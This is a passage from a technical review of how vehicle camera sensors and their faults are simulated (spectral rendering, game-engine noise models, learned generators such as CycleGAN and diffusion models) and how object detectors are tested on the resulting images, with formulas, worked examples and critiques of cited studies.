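| Condition | Standard camera, learned exposure | Optimised camera, average-brightness exposure | Everything optimised together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured noise and normal blur | 31.6 | 29.7 | 33.1 |
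| 20 times the noise | 27.2 | 28.9 | 31.9 |
| 4 times the motion blur | 26.9 | 27.2 | 31.7 |

The advantage is small under normal conditions but grows to 3 to 5 points under difficult ones. With strong noise, the learned exposure control on the standard camera set longer exposures, which reduced the noise but blurred moving objects. The joint method balanced noise against blur and also selected sensors with larger pixels. Retraining the detector was essential, since mean AP in CARLA fell from 32.5 to 23.3% when the group kept the detector fixed. The results therefore describe what a new design could achieve, not how an existing vehicle would perform.

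The Waymo test adds simulated noise and blur to images that already contained some of both. Yan and colleagues also assume a shutter that exposes all lines at once, and they leave out dark current because they expect short exposures at room temperature. An exposure controller trained this way has not been trained on a hot sensor, where a longer exposure collects more dark electrons along with the light, or on a rolling shutter, where a shorter exposure does not correct the skew that makes a lamp post appear to lean.

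## How is a complete virtual camera built?

A complete virtual camera joins models of the lens, sensor, exposure control and ISP into one program and supplies them with light from a computer-generated street. A fair test of a new sensor needs light that has not already passed through another camera, so the images that most driving simulators work with are unsuitable.

### Why finished colour images are not enough

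According to *Using Simulation to Quantify the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2023), other simulators begin with 8-bit colour images, often from an unspecified device. These images store three numbers per pixel, which depend on the camera's colour filters.

Suppose camera A's red filter passes 0, 40 and 80% of the light at 540, 590 and 630 nanometres, and its green filter passes 80, 40 and 0%. A yellow lamp that emits 100 units at 590 nanometres gives a red value of 40 and a green value of 40. A mixture of 50 units at 540 and 50 units at 630 gives the same values. Camera B has the same filters except at 590 nanometres, where red passes 60% and green 20%. It records 60 and 20 for the yellow lamp but 40 and 40 for the mixture. No program can work out camera B's image from camera A's, because the lamp and the mixture look identical in camera A's image.

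Spectral radiance avoids this problem. It is the power of the light that leaves a point in a given direction, listed separately for each wavelength. Once a lens model has turned it into light on the sensor, the average number of photoelectrons in a pixel is

μ = A × t × Σ E(λ) × F(λ) × Q(λ) × Δλ.

A is the pixel's area, t is the exposure time, and E(λ) is the number of photons that arrive per second, per unit of area and per nanometre. F is the share of photons that the colour filter passes, Q is the share of those that free an electron, and Δλ is the width of each wavelength step. To test a different sensor, an engineer changes A, F and Q and keeps the same street scene.

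Finished images also lack brightness range. According to *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2025), lamps in night scenes can be up to five orders of magnitude brighter than nearby dark areas, while an 8-bit image has only 256 levels. Finished images usually lack distance information too. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* rejects the driving datasets BDD and KITTI for aperture tests because they often don't specify the optics and typically lack a depth value for each pixel. Testing with real hardware would require a vehicle carrying several synchronised cameras with different apertures, and people would have to label all the images.

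### From a traffic simulation to a labelled image

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*, describe an open-source virtual camera that Stanford University developed with two Chinese universities. The system starts with a database of three-dimensional models, which then held more than 200 buildings, 100 vehicles and 80 pedestrians. A traffic simulator called SUMO places the road users and sets their speeds, so that cars brake at red lights and people cross the road. A second program adds buildings, trees and street lights at random. The user chooses the type of road, the traffic density and the time of day.

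The rendering program PBRT then calculates how light travels through the scene. It follows rays backwards from points on the sensor, through the lens and out into the street, where they meet surfaces with the optical properties of paint, glass or cloth. The lens is modelled as separate glass surfaces that bend each wavelength differently, and PBRT imitates diffraction by randomly changing the direction of rays that pass close to the edge of the aperture. The group added a traffic-sign material that reflects light back towards its source. PBRT can also move each object during the exposure, which blurs a fast car more than a slow one.

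Each ray also returns the identity and distance of the object it hits, so the program labels every pixel with little extra computation. These labels can be too detailed, because they include cars that no person labelling a photograph would notice, such as one hidden behind a tree except for a few pixels. In a later experiment, the group therefore ignored cars that covered less than about 10 by 15 pixels, which removed 24% of the cars but only 0.14% of the labelled pixels.

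The program ISETCam converts the light on the sensor into voltages and digital values, then reconstructs the colours and applies the other processing steps. The sensor in the 2019 paper has a read noise of 1 millivolt and a dark signal of 1 millivolt per second. The dark signal adds less than 0.02 millivolts in an exposure of a sixtieth of a second, so this sensor is effectively cold. To simulate a sensor 60 °C hotter, an engineer has to supply a new dark signal value. If dark current doubles every 7.5 °C, the new value is 256 millivolts per second, or about 4.3 millivolts in the same exposure.

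The group's first test compared pixels 3 and 6 micrometres wide on a sensor of fixed size. They fine-tuned a Faster R-CNN detector on 8,000 real images from BDD and tested it on 1,500 synthetic images. Up to about 40 m, the detector performed equally well with both cameras. Beyond that, it detected cars and pedestrians about 5 m further away with the smaller pixels, at the same average precision.

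### Testing a camera before it exists

In a larger study the same year, *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) rendered about 5,000 city scenes under skies recorded between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. They modelled the camera on an automotive sensor from ON Semiconductor with a 6 mm wide-angle lens. For each camera design, they trained a Mask R-CNN detector from scratch on 3,000 images and tested it on 750 others. Their main measure was the distance at which AP for cars falls to 50%.

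The paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about pixel size. The results section gives distances from 55 to 110 m and describes them as increasing with pixel size, whereas the discussion gives 115 m for 1.5-micrometre pixels and 98 m for 3-micrometre pixels. The discussion is more plausible, because a car covers fewer pixels when the pixels are larger. At 115 m, a car 1.5 m tall covers 52 rows of the smaller pixels, and at 98 m it covers 31 rows of the larger ones. Halving the pixel width increased the distance by only 17%, but would have doubled it if the detector simply needed a fixed number of pixels per car. Noise may be one reason for the modest gain, since a pixel half as wide collects a quarter of the light. Other vehicles and buildings also hide many distant cars.

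Exposure time mattered more, as the table shows. All the results are for 3-micrometre pixels.

| Light on the sensor | Exposure time | Distance at which AP is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lux | 12 ms | 125 m |
| | 0.12 ms | 140 m |
| | 0.012 ms | 100 m |
| 10 lux | 12 ms | 130 m |
| | Shorter exposures | 35 m or less |

Liu and colleagues then compared two exposure methods. One sets the exposure from a small area in the centre of the image, and the other merges three exposures. On average, the detector performed equally well with both. But in one scene, a shiny white car in the centre caused the first method to set a very short exposure, and the detector missed a red car in a building's shadow. It found the red car when the exposures were merged. Such scenes were too rare to affect AP, but an engineer can find them by looking for images in which the detector succeeds with only one of the methods.

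In daylight, detectors showed no significant difference in performance between RAW data and finished images, and a tone curve that looked extreme to people did not reduce performance. *RAWild* reported poor results for unprocessed RAW data, but its detectors started from standard pretrained weights, while these were trained from scratch. Training from scratch lets a network adapt to whatever the camera produces, so the daylight result needs the same caution as Buckler's results with retrained networks.

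### Thirteen cameras by day and by night

In the 2023 study, Liu and colleagues tested 13 simulated cameras with one fixed detector, YOLOv5, pretrained on the everyday photographs in COCO. The cameras had a common type of Sony sensor, pixel sizes from 1 to 4.2 micrometres, f-numbers from 1.9 to 10.9, and lenses that were perfect apart from diffraction. The group built 300 scenes, each with a single car on a country road, with 50 scenes at each of six distances (25, 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 m). They rendered the scenes by day and by night and limited the exposure to 16 ms.

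One study tested whether a camera's sharpness predicts how far away it can detect a car. It measured sharpness as MTF50, in cycles per millimetre on the sensor, and averaged AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. By day, raising MTF50 from 75 to 125 cycles per millimetre, which would be a very large improvement in consumer photography, extended the distance at which AP is 50% by about 20 m. Some cameras with equal MTF50 still differed in detection performance by up to three standard deviations, so MTF50 leaves out something that affects detection.

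Darkness had a far greater effect than any difference between the cameras. In slides on the same work, *Designing scenes to quantify the performance of automotive perception systems*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2023) plot the daytime distances on a scale from 50 to 250 m and the night-time distances on a scale from 0 to 50 m. The nearest car stood at 25 m, so any shorter distance is an extrapolation. The detector also contributes to the drop, because the group did not retrain it and only a small share of COCO's photographs were taken in low light.

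For one camera, they varied the light in smaller steps. Above 10 lux, more light no longer improved detection. At 150 m, more light sometimes made it worse because the exposure rule had saturated part of the image.

Mask R-CNN and YOLOv5 are now old detectors, so the distances in both studies are mainly of historical interest. The virtual camera has developed further since then. *ISETAuto* (Liu, Farrell and Wandell, 2021) compared vehicle detection from depth maps, camera images and both together. *ISETHDR* (2025) then greatly reduced the computation needed to change the lighting.

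### Changing the light without rendering again

The *ISETHDR* dataset contains 2,000 scenes on country roads with cars, cyclists, pedestrians and deer. The program renders each scene four times: once lit only by the sky, once by headlights, once by street lights and once by all other lamps. Light from separate sources adds up, so the total radiance is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄,

where each L is one of the four maps and each weight w sets the strength of that source. Lowering the sky's weight turns day into dusk within seconds, without tracing a single new ray. The lens model then spreads light from bright lamps with a PSF that includes scattering from dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture. It leaves out reflections between lens elements.

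Liu and colleagues used the dataset to test two kinds of sensor. The first has a large and a small light-sensitive element in each pixel, and the small one is 100 times less sensitive. Compared with a standard sensor, AP for cars stayed at 39% and AP for people rose only from 22.4 to 24.4%, which they do not consider significant. Yet in one scene the sensor revealed a motorcyclist hidden by headlight glare. As with the white car in 2019, an average over many scenes can obscure a large benefit in a few dangerous ones. The second sensor replaces one of the two green filters in each block with a clear one, and it raised AP for cars from 32 to 35%.

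The scenes are static. Testing rolling shutter, LED flicker or the delay of an exposure controller requires moving scenes, which the group was still developing.

### Game engines with an added noise model

Game engines produce video much faster than PBRT does. CARLA, which is based on the Unreal game engine, can also steer a virtual car while the test is running. Its images contain no realistic sensor noise, so an engineer has to add it afterwards.

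Yan and Dansereau (2024), in *TaCOS*, do this with a formula that they calibrate on a physical camera:

σ² = (G/G₀) × σₚ² × I + (G/G₀)² × σᵣ².

Here σ² is the variance of a pixel's value, I is its average value, G is the gain and G₀ is the gain during calibration. The constants σₚ and σᵣ describe photon noise and what the paper calls thermal noise. If the gain doubles and the pixel value stays the same, half as many photons produced that value, so the photon term doubles, while the constant term grows fourfold.

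The thermal term has no temperature variable, so a hot sensor needs a new calibration in a climate chamber or an extra term for dark current. The method also assumes a lens without distortion, chromatic aberration or defocus. Yan and Dansereau tested it in CARLA by designing a pair of cameras for measuring depth. They kept the lighting constant, so their driving experiment did not include dusk. They point out that an engineer could add blur and distortion to the rendering program, and the ray-traced PSFs from *SOLAS* would be one way to do so.

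### Sending existing data through a new sensor

A sensor model can be completely separate from the rendering program, as in *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026). Its first layer renders a clean, noise-free sequence with depth, motion and labels. The second layer converts that sequence into measurements from colour cameras, lidar, thermal cameras or other sensors. An engineer can therefore replay one sequence through many sensors or settings without rendering it again.

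The second layer also accepts data from other sources. In one example, the group ran a CARLA driving sequence through a model of a lidar that counts single photons. A pedestrian's sideways movement blurred the measurement and caused depth errors of more than 3 m, which might keep the lidar from detecting the person. CARLA's own output would not have revealed this problem.

Existing data limits what the sensor model can do. A video with 30 frames per second doesn't show what happened between frames, so a program has to estimate the motion during an exposure. A dataset without depth lacks the input that a lidar model needs. When the group converted ordinary colour video, the unknown white balance and tone curve of the original camera introduced errors before the sensor model ran. The same difficulties arise when a program reverses an ISP.

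For colour cameras, *VisionSIM* includes photon noise, read noise, motion blur, saturation and rounding, but not dark current. Its published dataset covers only indoor scenes, and because it separates its layers, it cannot fully simulate complex weather such as fog. Its structure is useful for testing a hot camera on the road, but the tool is not yet complete enough for that purpose.

### Streets reconstructed from real drives

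Instead of building a street from separate models, a program can reconstruct one from recordings. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews learned simulators of this kind, up to volume renderers. A neural radiance field is a network that gives the colour and density of any point in space. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of small, translucent blobs. In both cases, the colour of a pixel is a sum along its line of sight,

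C = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob or sample, counted from the camera, and αᵢ its opacity. If the first blob has a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 50%, and an opaque blob behind it has a brightness of 100, the pixel's value is 150. The program adjusts all colours and opacities until the computed images match the recorded ones.

The reconstruction looks like the real street because it is made from photographs of it, but this is also a weakness in sensor tests. If the recordings are finished images, the reconstructed colours include the effects of the original camera's tone curve and white balance, and lamps that were clipped in the recordings remain clipped. Changes in exposure cause a further error. If the camera brightened its images as the car drove into a shadow, the same wall has two different brightnesses in the recordings, and the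 reconstruction may contain a false translucent haze that accounts for the difference.

Including the imaging chain in the reconstruction reduces these errors. The program can fit RAW values instead of processed ones and divide by the known exposure time and gain. For a rolling shutter, it computes each line from the camera's position when it read that line. Reconstructed colours still have only three channels, so they cannot replace spectral radiance when the new sensor has different filters. Views far from the original route also contain gaps where no camera recorded the surfaces.

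The table compares the four routes. The entries for reconstructed drives follow from how the method works, not from a test of a particular system.

| Route | Freedom to change the scene | Sensor fidelity | Labels | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral rendering (Stanford system) | High, within the available 3D models | Highest, includes wavelength, lens and true lamp brightness | Exact, for every pixel | High for each scene, low for each further sensor |
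| Game engine with added noise (*TaCOS* in CARLA) | High, and the car can react to the detector | Medium, depends on calibration and on the engine's output | Exact, for every pixel | Low |
| Existing data through a separate sensor model (*VisionSIM*) | None for recordings, high for new renderings | High for the sensor, limited by the source | Only those in the source | Low for recordings |
| Reconstructed drives | Limited to the area near the recorded route | Medium with RAW data, low with finished images | Transferred from the recording | High for each reconstruction, low for each further image |

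### A dark coat at dusk

A pedestrian in a dark coat stands 50 m from a hot camera at dusk, next to an oncoming car with its headlights on. The camera is the one from the earlier example, with a 20 ms exposure, a read noise of 2 electrons and a dark signal of 0.4 electrons at 25 °C or 102.4 electrons at 85 °C. Suppose the road behind the pedestrian produces 40 photoelectrons per pixel and the coat produces 20. These values are consistent with the few dozen photons per pixel that Liu and colleagues expect in dim parts of night scenes.

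With spectral rendering, an engineer takes a road scene from *ISETHDR* and multiplies the sky map by 0.01, which dims a daytime sky from 3,000 candelas per square metre to 30 and leaves the headlights at full strength. Darkening the pedestrian's coat requires a new rendering, because the coat's brightness is already part of the four maps. The lens model then spreads the lamps' light, and in this example the glare adds 300 electrons to every pixel around the pedestrian. Finally, ISETCam adds the noise of a hot sensor and subtracts the average dark signal.

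An engineer using a game engine arranges the same scene in CARLA and saves a finished 8-bit image. If white stands for 10,000 electrons and the tone curve has an exponent of 1/2.2, the coat has a pixel value of 15 and the road 21. Reversing the curve recovers both brightnesses fairly well. But if the headlights are really 100 times as bright as white, the image records only 1% of their light, so the same lens model adds 3 electrons of glare instead of 300.

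The coat and the road differ by 20 electrons in every case. The table gives this difference divided by the noise of a road pixel.

| | Sensor at 25 °C | Sensor at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Headlights off, either route | 3.00 | 1.65 |
| Headlights on, spectral rendering | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Headlights on, finished 8-bit image | 2.90 | 1.64 |

With the headlights off, the game engine is good enough if the engineer adds the dark current. With the headlights on, it makes the pedestrian look much clearer than a real camera would. Spectral rendering shows that glare is then the main problem and that cooling the sensor would help very little. From the engine's finished image, an engineer would wrongly conclude that heat is the main problem and that cooling would nearly double the visibility of the coat. Saving the engine's image before it clips the lamps would remove most of this error.

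These ratios apply to single pixels, and the pedestrian covers about 1,360 of them. When the signal is averaged over the whole body, the coat stands out from the road even in the worst case, so a detector could still find the pedestrian. The result depends on how the ISP processes the noise and on what the network has learned. The engineer therefore has to run the detector on many images of the scene, each with new random noise, and repeat the test with the sensor at 25 °C.

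## Can a learned image generator replace a physical camera model?

A virtual camera needs a separate formula for each effect, with parameters that an engineer has to measure. A model of a hot sensor does not cover raindrops or fog, for which Yu and Li cite separate published models. Even image noise, which has well-established formulas, is hard to describe completely. In *Noise Synthesis for Low-Light Image Denoising with Diffusion Models*, Lu, Achddou and Süsstrunk (2025) find that the part that does not depend on light is especially difficult. In dim images it includes bands and gradual shifts in brightness across the frame, which a simple read-noise term leaves out. A network could learn such patterns from example images without anyone writing an equation for them.

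### Turning a cool image into a hot one

The most direct training data would be pairs of images showing the same street through a cool sensor and a hot one. Such pairs are almost impossible to record in traffic because the street changes while the sensor heats up. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a network that needs only two separate collections of images for training. It can turn horses into zebras or summer landscapes into winter ones.

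Yu and Li's version has four networks. The forward generator, g_F, turns a room-temperature image x into a hot one. The forward discriminator, d_F, scores an image, and the score should be near 1 for a hot training image and near 0 for a synthetic one. A backward generator, g_B, and a backward discriminator, d_B, do the same for the step from hot to cool.

In a dissertation that describes the method in detail, Yu (2022), in *Synthetic Imagery Data Generation for Training and Testing Deep Learning Models*, gives the forward loss as

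A_F = mean of (1 − d_F(y))² + mean of (d_F(g_F(x)))²,

where y is a hot example. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower this value and the generator to raise it. With scores of 0.9 for a hot example and 0.2 for a synthetic image, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, the loss rises to 0.37. The discriminator compares synthetic images with hot images in general, never with a hot image of the same street, so the training images don't need to form pairs.

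With this loss alone, the generator could produce the same convincing hot image for every input, a failure called mode collapse. The cycle loss works against it:

C = mean of ‖x − g_B(g_F(x))‖ + mean of ‖y − g_F(g_B(y))‖.

The double bars stand for the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. An image converted from cool to hot and back should match the original. If two different streets became the same hot image, the backward generator could not restore both. Training adjusts the generators to maximise A_F + A_B − λC and the discriminators to minimise it, where A_B is the backward loss and λ is the weight of the cycle loss.

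The cycle loss doesn't guarantee that the labels stay correct. If the forward generator moved every stop sign 20 pixels to the right and the backward generator moved it back, the loss would be zero but the bounding boxes would be wrong.

Noise from a hot sensor can destroy the information needed to see a distant sign, but the cycle loss penalises any change that the backward generator cannot undo, so training favours noise that is easier to remove than real noise. The forward generator also has no random input, so it adds the same noise to a given street image every time, while a real sensor records different noise in each exposure.

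### Testing the hundredfold claim

Yu and Li trained their networks for 11.5 hours on 2,000 room-temperature images and 2,000 unpaired hot ones. The forward generator then turned 162,000 room-temperature images into synthetic hot ones. They wanted to know whether an engineer with only 2,000 real hot images could use the synthetic ones to better estimate the errors of the three-stage stop-sign cascade described earlier.

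The table shows the share of patches without a stop sign that each stage wrongly accepted. The combined rate is the product of the three.

| Hot test images | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164,000 reference images | 14.67% | 6.42% | 5.85% | 5.51 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,000 reference images | 5.60% | 8.57% | 0% | 0 |
| 2,000 reference and 162,000 synthetic images | 14.76% | 5.27% | 4.78% | 3.72 × 10⁻⁴ |

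In the abstract, Yu and Li claim that the method reduces the validation error by a factor of up to 100. The error falls that much only in the first stage, from 9.07 to 0.09 percentage points. It falls by a factor of about 1.9 in the second stage and 5.5 in the third. The error in the combined rate, which determines how often the whole detector raises a false alarm, falls by a factor of about three, and the estimated rate is still a third too low.

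The zero in the small set is also less misleading than it looks. At the reference rate, the detector raises about one false alarm per 1,800 patches without a sign, so about a third of sets of 2,000 such patches would produce none. A careful engineer who saw no false alarms in 2,000 patches would conclude that the rate is probably below 15 × 10⁻⁴, which is correct but imprecise.

The experiment does not show whether heat makes the cascade miss more stop signs. The cascade found 93.64% of the signs in each of the three test sets because, as Yu explains, the thresholds came from fixed detection rates. Each set had its own thresholds, chosen to reach those rates. The false-alarm rates in the table therefore belong to three slightly different detectors, whereas a vehicle on the road has only one set of thresholds.

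The most serious problem is that the hot images used as the reference came from a physical model, although the dissertation calls them real. This explains how every synthetic image could have an exact hot counterpart. Like the neural emulator of cracked glass, the network learned to imitate a simulation, so it would have copied any error in how the physical model simulated dark current.

The experiment therefore does not show whether a learned generator is more accurate than the physical model. It suggests that a few thousand unpaired images may be enough to learn a noise texture. With images from a camera in a climate chamber, the same method could learn effects that the physical model omits.

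### Choosing the severity

A CycleGAN learns a single condition, so tests at 60, 70 and 85 °C would need three collections of hot images and three rounds of training. In their parameterised version of 2023, Yu and Li use one generator for a whole range of conditions. It takes an image and a number q that specifies the desired condition, and a single discriminator scores the result. If a camera recorded image x under condition p, training enforces two rules:

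G(G(x, q), p) ≈ x and G(x, p) ≈ x.

The first is the cycle rule again. The second means the generator should leave an image unchanged if it already has the requested condition. This discourages unnecessary changes, such as a different shade of red on the sign.

Yu describes a test in which the generator learned from 201,000 images taken at various light levels and then produced a low-light version of each.

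| Test images | Stop signs found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low-light reference | 87% | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low-light synthetic | 88% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

This test does provide an estimate of how many signs the detector misses. The estimate is 2% with the original images, 13% with the reference images and 12% with the synthetic ones. However, Yu calls the 201,000 reference images real without explaining how anyone could have photographed so many streets again in weaker light. They may have come from a simulation, as in the 2018 experiment.

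The method needs only a few examples of the extreme condition, but many examples of other conditions. It is also unlikely to work far beyond the range of its training images. In the earlier example of a hot sensor, dark current grows sixteenfold between 55 and 85 °C. A generator trained only on images taken at 25 to 55 °C would have to extrapolate this increase, and the discriminator would have no 85 °C images for comparison.

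*Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception* (Xu, Souly and Brahma, 2021) describes generative adversarial networks (GANs) as promising for rare cases because their images can look like real data. But a GAN learns this resemblance from example images, so it has no guidance for conditions the examples don't cover. A dark-current formula can also be wrong at 85 °C, but an engineer can correct it with a few measurements taken with the lens covered. Correcting the GAN would require new images and retraining.

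### Diffusion models for camera noise

Lu and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random numbers into an image or a noise pattern in many small steps. They start with pairs of RAW photographs of motionless scenes, one exposed for about 0.1 seconds and the other for about 10 seconds. They brighten the short exposure to match the long one, then subtract the long one to leave only the noise. They add Gaussian noise to this pattern until it is unrecognisable, and train a network to reverse the process. Given new random numbers, the trained network generates new camera noise, so a program can produce many noisy versions of the same street scene.

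The network's inputs include the clean image, the position of each pixel and the camera setting. One branch treats every pixel separately, which suits photon noise. The other uses neighbouring pixels and pixel positions, so it can reproduce bands.

The usual schedule for adding and removing Gaussian noise makes the generated noise too weak. In a simplified case, if the camera noise has variance s² and the last step has to remove Gaussian noise of variance r², the result has a variance of only

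s⁴ / (s² + r²).

With s² = 4 and r² = 1, this is 3.2 instead of 4, so a detector tested on such images would look better than it is. Lu and colleagues largely avoid this by using less Gaussian noise in the final steps.

They tested the generated noise by training a denoising network on it and applying that network to real photographs. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. SID and ELD are collections of low-light photographs. The exposure ratio is the long exposure time divided by the short one. The hybrid method calculates photon noise with a formula and learns the rest with an adversarial network.

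| Photographs and exposure ratio | Physical model | Hybrid | Diffusion | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SID, 100 | 41.21 | 39.93 | 42.55 | 42.40 |
| SID, 250 | 38.54 | 35.42 | 39.67 | 39.68 |
| SID, 300 | 35.35 | 32.50 | 37.24 | 36.95 |
| ELD, 100 | 45.06 | 44.09 | 45.13 | 44.75 |
| ELD, 200 | 43.20 | 40.99 | 41.36 | 41.04 |

The diffusion model was trained on SID and clearly beats the physical model on SID photographs. On ELD, it matches the physical model at a ratio of 100 but scores 1.84 decibels lower at 200, or about 50% more squared error. Training on real pairs gave an even lower score there, so the shortfall probably comes from the SID examples rather than the diffusion method. The physical model may also have an advantage on ELD because it comes from the same paper as those photographs.

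The network's ability to extrapolate to new camera settings is also limited, because it learns a separate code for each combination of ISO and exposure ratio. A combination missing from the training data has no trained code. A noise formula, by contrast, works for any gain. The network also does not take temperature as an input. An exposure of 0.1 seconds is much longer than a camera on a moving car can use.

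Kim, Lee and Yoo (2025) developed *GuidNoise* because earlier generators often fail on new devices, ISO settings and shutter speeds. Their diffusion model uses one pair of noisy and clean images from the target camera instead of the camera settings, and adds similar noise to another clean image without retraining.

An engineer testing vehicle cameras could therefore photograph a test chart with a cool and a hot camera and transfer the noise to thousands of street images. But one pair captures the noise at only one temperature and exposure, so a test at 85 °C would still need a reference pair with the hot camera at 85 °C. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues have tested object detectors on their images.

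### Keeping objects and labels intact

Lu and colleagues' generator outputs only noise, so the objects stay in place and the labels remain valid unless the noise hides an object completely. Networks that redraw the whole image are riskier. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial networks tend to lose objects when making large changes, such as turning day into night, and designed their own network to preserve them (*GAN-Based Day-to-Night Image Style Transfer for Nighttime Vehicle Detection*).

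Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) check labels in the most detail, in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. Their diffusion models change the weather and scenery in a driving simulator, while the simulator calculates the car's motion. They left out changes such as snow, which might require different steering. A second network compares the shape of the road in the original and altered images, and rejects the altered image if the similarity is below 0.9.

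Between 52 and 99% of the generated images were valid, depending on the method. Inpainting, which keeps the road's original pixels and repaints everything else, did best. People judged a sample of image pairs and agreed on 87 of them. The automatic check had accepted 51 of those 87, including 3 in which the road had changed. Baresi and colleagues report this as a 3% error, but it is 6% of the accepted pairs. If a detector fails only once in a thousand images, label errors could easily outnumber its real failures.

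Inpainting works for these lane-keeping systems because they depend only on the road. A stop-sign test would also have to leave the signs unchanged. But leaving objects unchanged would make a simulated camera fault unrealistic, because a real hot sensor adds noise to the whole image, including the signs.

### Combining formulas with learned parts

A hybrid can use physics for the parts of the camera that engineers understand and learn the rest. The hybrid in the denoising table scored higher than a plain formula with Poisson and Gaussian noise, but in every row it scored lower than the full physical model. The learned part therefore helped, but less than a more detailed physical model would have.

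Learning can also set the parameters of a physical model. Lu and colleagues describe one such noise generator, which needs no manual calibration. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, tunes a sensor simulation using a measure of how much image collections differ. The parameters keep their physical meaning, so an engineer can still change the exposure or gain afterwards. However, a fitted parameter may compensate for an error elsewhere in the model. For example, if the training images contain blur that the model omits, the fitted noise could be too weak.

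Lu and colleagues also review a method that generates noise without a network. It calculates photon noise with the Poisson formula and takes all other noise from frames recorded in complete darkness. For a hot camera, an engineer could cover the lens, heat the sensor to 85 °C and record a few hundred frames at the exposure times used on the road. These frames would contain the sensor's actual hot pixels, bands and flickering pixels, and adding them to a street image would not move any object in it.

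A diffusion model could still supply a wider range of streets and weather. The scenery would have to be repainted and the labels checked before blur and noise are added to the whole image, because a network that redraws an image may also smooth away its noise. The repainted street is usually a finished 8-bit image, so this method is unsuitable for testing glare at night.

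## How do detectors perform on the generated images?

After generating the hard images, with formulas or with a network, an engineer runs a detector on them and counts its errors. The count means little unless the hard images differ from the easy ones only in the camera fault.

### Running the same scene twice

In a sound test, the detector processes each scene twice, once clean and once degraded, with the same weights and settings. Suppose the scenes contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector finds 800 in the clean images and 760 in the degraded ones. A comparison pedestrian by pedestrian shows that it lost 55 and gained 15. The standard error of the 4-point drop is then

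√(55 + 15 − 40²/1,000) / 1,000,

or about 0.8 percentage points. If the degraded images showed a different 1,000 pedestrians, it would be about 1.9 points, and the same drop would be much weaker evidence. Both figures are optimistic for video, where the same pedestrian appears in many frames. For random noise, the engineer also needs several degraded copies of each scene.

*Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (Hsiang and Chen, 2024) uses the driving simulator VTD, which creates new random traffic in every run. Hsiang and Chen therefore recorded each scene and replayed it exactly, changing only the weather or the camera fault.

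They also give severity in measurable units: rainfall in millimetres per hour, visibility in metres and the percentage of defective pixels. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, instead increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five steps. Like the strength of generic noise, these steps can be used to rank detectors but not to calculate a failure rate on the road.

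### What an average can hide

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pedestrians are near and 200 are more than 60 m away. In clean images, the detector finds 95% of the near ones and 60% of the distant ones. Blur lowers these figures to 94% and 30%. Overall recall falls only from 88% to 81%, even though the detector now misses half of the distant pedestrians it found in clean images. If the engineer then averages AP over ten object classes, a 7-point loss for pedestrians lowers the average by only 0.7 points.

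Detecting pedestrians beyond 60 m matters most at high speed. A car at 100 km/h needs about 83 m to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², so it can stop in time only for pedestrians farther away than that.

The type of error also matters, but AP can count a slightly misplaced box and a missed car as the same failure. A vehicle may still brake when the box around a car is slightly misplaced, but it may not if the detector misses the car entirely. The stop-sign box that shifted sideways in the earlier example, with an IoU of 0.6, would fail a test that requires 0.7.

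### Twenty-six ways for a camera to fail

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) covers far more faults than the experiments on single lenses or processing steps. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method that lists how each part of a device can fail and what happens when it does.

| Part | Failures |
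|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness, blur, broken glass, broken vibration reduction, dirt, flare, rain |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, heat, ice, salt water, sand, water, wind |
| Camera body | Electrical overload |
| Colour filter | Filter missing or not working |
| Sensor | Banding (parallel stripes), bright lines, dead pixels, dust spots |
| ISP | No output; no demosaicing; no correction of chromatic aberration, distortion, noise or sharpness |

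The method normally also ranks failures by risk. Ceccarelli and Secci found no reference data on which to base credible ratings, so their list doesn't show which failures are common.

The study's software library imitates 15 of the failures in 130 settings. It leaves out heat because heat can alter an image in many ways, so the study has no direct results for a hot sensor. The library edits finished images, so it draws dead pixels as black dots that don't go through demosaicing, and it overlays pictures of rain, dirt, ice and cracks on the street scene.

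Some settings still have a physical equivalent. One setting blurs the image by averaging squares of 10 by 10 pixels. This blur has a standard deviation of about 2.9 pixels, about the same as in the earlier example of a sensor 72 micrometres out of focus. No detector in the study scored above 60% AP at this setting, although a person can still make out the vehicles.

The noise settings are harder to interpret. The standard deviation ranges from 0.2 to 5, and Ceccarelli and Secci describe 5 as excessive. Noise at that level would be barely visible on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the program probably uses another scale.

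### Six detectors on broken cameras

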